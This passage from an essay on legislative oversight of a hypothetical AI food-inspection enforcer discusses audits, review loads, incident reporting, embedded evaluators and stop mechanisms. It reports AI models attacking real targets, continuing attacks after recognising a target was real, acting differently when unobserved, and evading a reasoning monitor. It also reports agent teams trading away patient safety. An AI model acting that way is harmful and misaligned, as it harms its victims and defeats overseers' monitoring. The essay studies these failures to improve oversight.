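Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, also argue that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. Widespread use of AI could reduce this variety because the systems share the same tendencies and fewer officials remain. They worry that a bureaucracy without it would be less able to resist extreme policies, even when the government pursuing them is legitimate. An enforcer that never argues might appeal to the coalition that enacted a law, but it would be just as obedient to a later government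 that wanted to ignore that law.

Uniformity can make errors easier for overseers to find and correct. If ten of the 200 human inspectors have misread the rule, a random check of twenty inspectors will miss all ten about a third of the time. But if the AI inspector has misread it, a check on any kitchen where the rule matters should reveal the error, and one correction will fix it everywhere.

But copies of a model don't always behave identically. In one of the intrusions, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all attacked the same company. In another, however, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after it identified the target as real, but usually carried on attacking when Anthropic restarted it from various points in the record. An overseer who had seen only the original run might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop. Overseers need to repeat their tests, because a system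 that misbehaves in 30% of attempts will pass a single test 70% of the time and five in a row about 17% of the time.

### Full records, doubtful reasons

Wuttke and colleagues think AI worsens the problem of hidden action, because even trained administrators struggle to see how a complex model reaches a decision. Kolt agrees that much remains hidden but notes that AI systems are in some ways easier to monitor than human agents. Developers can make an AI system record its activities automatically and can read the intermediate reasoning that many models write down before they act. Kolt cautions that this reasoning may not accurately reflect how the system works.

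The 2026 intrusions support both points. Anthropic had a detailed record of what the models did, including their written reasoning. In July it said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. In September the company withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

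The change of view came partly from experiments. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through the incident with clearer evidence that the target was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies, shown pieces of the original evidence without the rest of the record, were much more likely to identify them as coming from a real system. The model also acknowledged possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

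Written reasoning can also mislead automated overseers. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 intrusion, though it caught the others, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation.

An overseer of an AI enforcer may know much more than Congress usually does about what its agent did, without knowing why. For some purposes, experiments make up for this, because the overseer can have the system repeat a decision with one fact changed and no memory of the first attempt, which a human inspector can't do. If a food inspectorate suspected its AI system of favouring restaurant chains, it could give the system the same footage of a dirty kitchen twice, once labelled with a family restaurant's name and once with a chain's. A consistent difference would be good evidence of bias,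 whatever explanation the system produced. The main limitation is that a model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### Would people object?

Fire alarms may also work less well, because AI systems often lack clear and accessible ways for people to challenge their decisions, a problem Wuttke and colleagues call contestability. They also ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom on how people react to AI in government. Participants read descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, some handled by people and others with the help of AI.

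Descriptions that emphasised efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions emphasised that officials couldn't understand the system, that they couldn't easily stop using it, or that its decisions couldn't be challenged. The pattern was similar in all three areas.

The survey measured how people felt about imagined services, so it can't show how much control they would actually have, or whether those who felt powerless would complain more or give up. But it suggests that an AI enforcer could be popular at first for the wrong reasons. If the AI inspector processed licences quickly and fined dirty restaurants, diners might be pleased with it for years while the inspectorate lost the staff needed to replace the AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success".

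## Which oversight methods could be carried over to an AI enforcer?

A legislature that didn't want to become dependent on an AI enforcer would have to build in controls before switching the system on. The closest working examples are the safeguards that AI companies use on their own models. The companies designed them for research and commercial products, so we can only infer how they would work in law enforcement. The calculations below assume that the AI kitchen inspector has expanded from 20,000 kitchens to about 139,000 and makes 10 million decisions a day.

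### A closed list of powers

The simplest procedural control is a closed list of powers. The AI inspector may issue only warnings, small fines and 24-hour closures. Such a list directly counters jurisdiction creep. Human inspectors who wanted to fine restaurants for blocked fire exits could start writing the fines, but the AI inspector's software might have no command for issuing them.

The limits have to be enforced outside the model, by software that blocks a forbidden command whatever the model has concluded. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes limits of this kind for research models. The company now requires stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model. Its network controls are meant to prevent a single breach from giving a model access to the internet. It is also investing in ways for its own models to test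 these barriers continuously with simulated attacks. A legislature could demand similar tests from the supplier of an AI enforcer, but it would need its own experts to judge the results.

A system can also do a lot of harm while staying within each limit. At one decision every ten minutes, the AI inspector could impose the maximum $500 fine on the same restaurant 72 times a day, or $36,000 in total. Closing a kitchen for 24 hours every day amounts to revoking its licence. The statute would therefore need to limit totals as well as single acts, perhaps by allowing one fine a week for the same fault and no second closure without an official's approval. Limits on the system's powers would not prevent excessive leniency, because a system that passes every kitchen stays within them.

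### Holding grave decisions for a person

Notice and a waiting period would give officials time to stop a harmful decision before it took effect. Suppose the AI inspector must hold one decision in 10,000, or 1,000 a day, until an official has reviewed it. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 500 hours, a day's work for about 63 full-time reviewers. If restaurants open seven days a week and reviewers work five, the inspectorate would need about 88 reviewers.

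| Share of decisions held | Cases a day | Reviewers at half an hour a case | Reviewers at five minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 625 | 104 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 6,250 | 1,042 |

An inspectorate with too few staff would be tempted to spend five minutes on each case, which is long enough to look at a photograph but not to hear from the restaurant's owner. Every held decision would still have a human signature, so the legislature might not notice the change.

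Somebody also has to decide which cases are serious enough to hold for review. If the AI inspector decides, the same error can produce a bad decision and keep it from being reviewed. For example, a system that underestimated how much a closure harms a family restaurant might also classify the closure as minor. But to classify the cases themselves, officials would have to look at all 10 million decisions.

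A fixed rule based on the type of action would avoid both problems. The system might have to hold every closure, and every fine that takes a restaurant's total for the month above $1,000. Such a rule is crude, since $1,000 matters much more to a café than to a chain. It also misses serious mistakes that look routine until somebody falls ill, such as passing a kitchen full of contaminated meat. Officials would have to look for those mistakes by other means, such as random audits.

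The number of held cases may change without warning. If an updated model ordered twice as many closures, each reviewer would have 15 minutes for a case instead of 30. The statute should therefore specify what happens to cases that nobody reviews in time. If the closures take effect anyway, an overloaded office is approving every case it doesn't reach. If they lapse, the system can't close more kitchens than its reviewers can handle, but some dirty ones will stay open. This choice is a form of deck-stacking, because the first rule favours diners and the second favours restaurants.

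Delaying a closure can also be dangerous. If an AI inspector correctly found spoiled meat in a kitchen that serves 200 meals a day, a 24-hour wait would let the kitchen serve 200 more. As a compromise, the system could close a kitchen immediately, but the closure would lapse after two hours unless an official confirmed it. If 1,000 closures arrived evenly over a twelve-hour day and each took half an hour to review, about 42 officials on duty at any time could keep up.

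Delaying each new version of the system would take far less work than delaying individual decisions. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Anthropic similarly waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research that would make future models more capable. An inspectorate could use two weeks to run a new version on old cases and compare the results, which would probably reveal an update that had made inspections noticeably stricter.

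### Reasons, proof and expiry

A duty to give written reasons would do little to restrain an AI enforcer, which can write them in seconds. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a warning from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

A better rule would require the system to record facts that others can check, such as the photograph, the temperature reading, the rule it applied and the model version. An official could then repeat the decision or inspect the refrigerator. Schmitz and colleagues recommend designing monitoring tools for two groups, because public bodies often separate technical oversight from daily work. With such tools, an engineer would see the model's logs, while a food inspector would see the evidence in the terms inspectors normally use.

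A burden of proof could apply to single decisions and to the whole system. If a restaurant appealed, the inspectorate would have to prove that the violation had occurred. Before the system could operate, its supplier would have to show that it was accurate enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes something similar for training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration, because new capabilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI.

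The burden of proof matters a lot when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the supplier would need independent inspectors to check about 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the burden fell on restaurants instead, they would have to find the errors themselves, probably without access to the records. The supplier also shouldn't judge its own evidence.

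An expiry date could partly solve the problem of undoing drift. In the earlier bargaining example, the House, the Senate and the president wanted strictness levels of 30, 50 and 70 and agreed to raise the level from 10 to 45, but the president would veto any attempt to reverse a drift to 60. If the AI inspector's authority expired after a year, strictness would fall back to 10 unless that authority was renewed. The president could no longer keep strictness at 60 with a veto, because the House prefers 10 to anything above 50 and would reject a renewal at 60. Any renewal would again have to lie between 30 and 50.

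An expiry date works best if the inspectorate keeps enough people to run a basic service without the AI. If it has dismissed its human inspectors, expiry means no inspections, which is a strictness of 0. The House would then accept anything up to 60, so the drift could survive the renewal. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee scrutiny, since Congress twice renewed the law behind the NSA's phone records programme.

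### Notice, appeals and cheap complaints

Fire-alarm oversight works only if people know what has happened to them, have somewhere to complain, and someone is able to put things right. An AI enforcer could give better notice than most agencies do. Within seconds of fining a restaurant, an AI inspector could send it the photograph used as evidence, the rule and instructions for an appeal.

Restaurants notified of the inspectorate's decisions would report excessive strictness but not leniency. The inspectorate could publish its passes as well as its penalties, with a random sample of the images, so that diners' groups could look for dirty kitchens that had passed. Cooks might reasonably object to strangers watching them work, so the inspectorate would have to obscure faces or limit who could see the images.

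Appeals also take staff time. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is a penalty, or 10,000 penalties a day, and restaurants appeal 5% of them. At an hour each, those 500 appeals would occupy about 63 officials full-time. If AI tools wrote appeals for almost nothing and restaurants appealed 80% of penalties, the inspectorate would need 1,000 officials to handle them.

An owner who spends an evening writing an appeal also shows that the decision mattered, and an appeal that a chatbot wrote in seconds is weaker evidence of this. Charging a fee or requiring a sworn statement would reduce the number of appeals, but the Chicago evidence suggests that these obstacles can deter people with good reasons to complain. Allowing one appeal per penalty, with the camera footage as the main evidence, might do less harm. It would make false claims easier to detect without making honest ones much harder to file.

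If thousands of restaurants appeal because the system has misread the same rule, officials can deal with those appeals together. They would need to group the appeals by decision and rule instead of by wording, because owners who used the same chatbot might send nearly identical letters about unrelated mistakes. The inspectorate could use AI to group them, provided that people checked a sample of the results.

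Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents' activities visible and to support liability for what they do. For example, the inspectorate could owe an automatic payment for every wrongful closure, which would give owners a reason to appeal and the inspectorate a reason to find faults early. But if the inspectorate paid only for wrongful closures, it could save money by making the system lenient, so it would also have to face some penalty for dirty kitchens that passed.

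### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Some laws already require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also provides fire-alarm oversight, because members of the public can report incidents to the office themselves.

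That alarm probably wouldn't go off if the AI inspector started punishing the wrong restaurants. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If a fault closed 10,000 restaurants for a day and each lost $3,000, the total loss would be only $30 million. The law also puts its duties on the model's developer, not on the agency that uses the model.

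Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harm, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days if someone has died and two days for some widespread incidents. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes many by the police, courts and welfare authorities but doesn't mention food inspection, so Article 73 might not cover the AI inspector.

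Timing is also a problem. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. The rules for the listed uses could then start as late as December 2027, and Article 73 would have little practical effect until they did. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both SB 53 and the EU Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around its oversight.

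A legislature that created an AI enforcer would therefore need to write a reporting duty into the enforcer's own statute. It might give the inspectorate two days from discovery to announce any fault that affected more than 100 kitchens. Stanton reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal law to make developers disclose serious incidents, with the most sensitive details going only to regulators or independent evaluators. This would keep dangerous information from the public while ensuring that someone besides the developer knew it.

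A reporting duty depends on somebody being willing to report, so whistleblowers need protection too. SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who noticed that the AI inspector favoured restaurant chains would probably have to rely on general employment law. When OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026, it began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). An internal channel can work for mistakes that managers would want to fix, but when managers have already accepted a problem, staff need a protected way to report it to someone outside, such as a court or a legislative committee.

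### What random audits can catch

Police-patrol oversight needs a random sample and someone who can recognise a mistake. If a fault affects a share *p* of decisions, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one faulty decision is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance.

| How often the fault occurs | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 decision in 100 | 299 |
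| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| Once in 10 million decisions | 9.5 million |

About 3,000 random checks are enough to find a fault that occurs once in 1,000 decisions. The inspectorate's fifty officials, each checking 100 decisions a day, could finish them in less than a day. But if the system makes one disastrous decision in 10 million, 3,000 checks have only a 0.03% chance of finding it. Random audits are therefore good at finding recurring faults but almost useless against a single disaster. Only a limit on the system's powers or a review beforehand could reliably prevent one.

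A recurring fault can do a lot of harm before auditors find it. With 3,000 checks a day, auditors need one day for a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one decision in 1,000, and ten days for one that affects one in 10,000. In both cases the system has made about 10,000 mistakes by then, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but causes fewer mistakes each day. To halve that number, the inspectorate would have to check twice as many decisions a day.

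Auditors could improve these odds by taking more of their sample from decisions that do more harm, such as closures. They should choose the sample after the system has acted, so that it can't behave better in the cases they will check. They also need to allow for ordinary mistakes. A system that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions will produce about three errors in every 3,000 checks, so one error doesn't reveal a new fault, but a jump from three to fifteen probably would.

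These figures hold only if auditors recognise every mistake. If they noticed only half, they would need to check about 6,000 decisions instead of 3,000. Some mistakes are also invisible in the records, because a camera may not show what is at the back of a refrigerator, so officials would have to visit to find them. Fifty officials could make 200 visits a day. If the system had wrongly passed one kitchen in 100, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one such kitchen in a day.

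### AI monitors

AI monitors can check far more activity than people can. In the system OpenAI described in its August 2026 article, simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

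A similar monitor could review every decision by the AI inspector, but people would still have to handle its alarms. If it flagged one decision in 10,000, officials would receive another 1,000 cases a day. As with the complaints discussed earlier, most of these alarms could be false even if the monitor was quite accurate.

Adding more monitors won't necessarily solve this. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents that all used the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets. Even a program that treated 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test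 and nobody else would have cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who wrote separate parts of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In another task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An overseer therefore can't use a model's general ability, or its results on a different task, to predict how safely a team will behave.

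In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained much less of it in the news task. Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned jobs even when they saw harm that they would have dealt with alone. This resembles Gailmard's model of committees that leave audits to each other, but the committees want to avoid the work, whereas the agents seem mostly to have followed their instructions too narrowly.

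Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program. The most reliable solution was to give one agent responsibility for overall safety and authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. In a separate set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Adding an ethics lead from outside the team's normal chain of command made the proposals of one model, Claude Opus 4.1, more ethical than the single agent's.

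The AI inspector might also consist of several agents, one to read the images, one to apply the rules and one to choose the penalty, each with its own monitor. All three monitors might then approve their parts of a closure that was wrong as a whole. The findings of Srinivasan and colleagues suggest making one monitor responsible for the final decision and giving it the power to put that decision on hold. This is only an inference, because the agents in the study were building products, not monitoring an enforcer, and all of them used Claude models. The monitor responsible for the final decision could also have a blind spot, so officials would still need to audit its work.

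### Evaluators inside the company

Auditors who see only a finished system may miss problems in how the company trained or supervises it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is still using a model internally. Such tests also reveal little about whether the company's own monitoring covers every use, or how staff respond to warnings. Apollo has an interest in the idea, since it tests AI models and has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument seems sound.

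In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, which rules out owning shares in the company, and expertise in how tests can go wrong.

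*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI laboratories. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges's objection about authority is the strongest reason to doubt this comparison, because a bank can't withdraw its regulator's powers.

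A legal duty to accept embedded evaluators would answer part of the objection, because a company could no longer end the arrangement when it received bad news. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, outside testing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development across the industry. According to Stanton, the evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to every leading company's safety practices and risk controls. The law would still need to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators, since an evaluator who hopes to win the next contract has a reason to soften criticism.

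For the AI inspector, evaluators would need access to both the supplier and the inspectorate. They could find out at the supplier, for instance, that the training data came from human inspectors who had favoured the chains, and they could check at the inspectorate whether officials really spent half an hour on each held case. The evaluators would resemble inspectors general, and might be as easy to dismiss if the law didn't protect them.

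### Who can stop the system?

Once monitors or evaluators find a fault, somebody must be able to stop the AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. For research, the company has built a central system that tracks models and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

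If the AI inspector worked a twelve-hour day, it would make about 8,100 decisions every 35 seconds. People would take much longer than that to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors identify suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In that hour, the AI inspector would make more than 800,000 decisions. But the rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so staff don't have to wait until everyone agrees on what went wrong before pausing the activity.

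An order that only stopped new decisions would leave wrongly closed kitchens shut, so the order should probably also suspend recent penalties until an official has confirmed them. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop models if Control Room fails, which makes sense for research, where a pause mostly causes delay. If the AI inspector stopped completely, nobody would be checking most kitchens. In many cases it would be safer to remove the system's power to fine and close restaurants but let it keep recording temperatures and sending warnings.

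Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, under an administrative process designed to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", as Stanton quotes the essay. An AI enforcer also raises the question of who could stop the government's own system. In the United States, Congress probably couldn't give that power to one of its committees, because after *INS v. Chadha* the courts would likely treat it as a legislative veto. Congress could give the power to an official, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president who liked what the system was doing might be able to fire them. A judge would be much harder to remove, but would usually have to wait for someone to sue.
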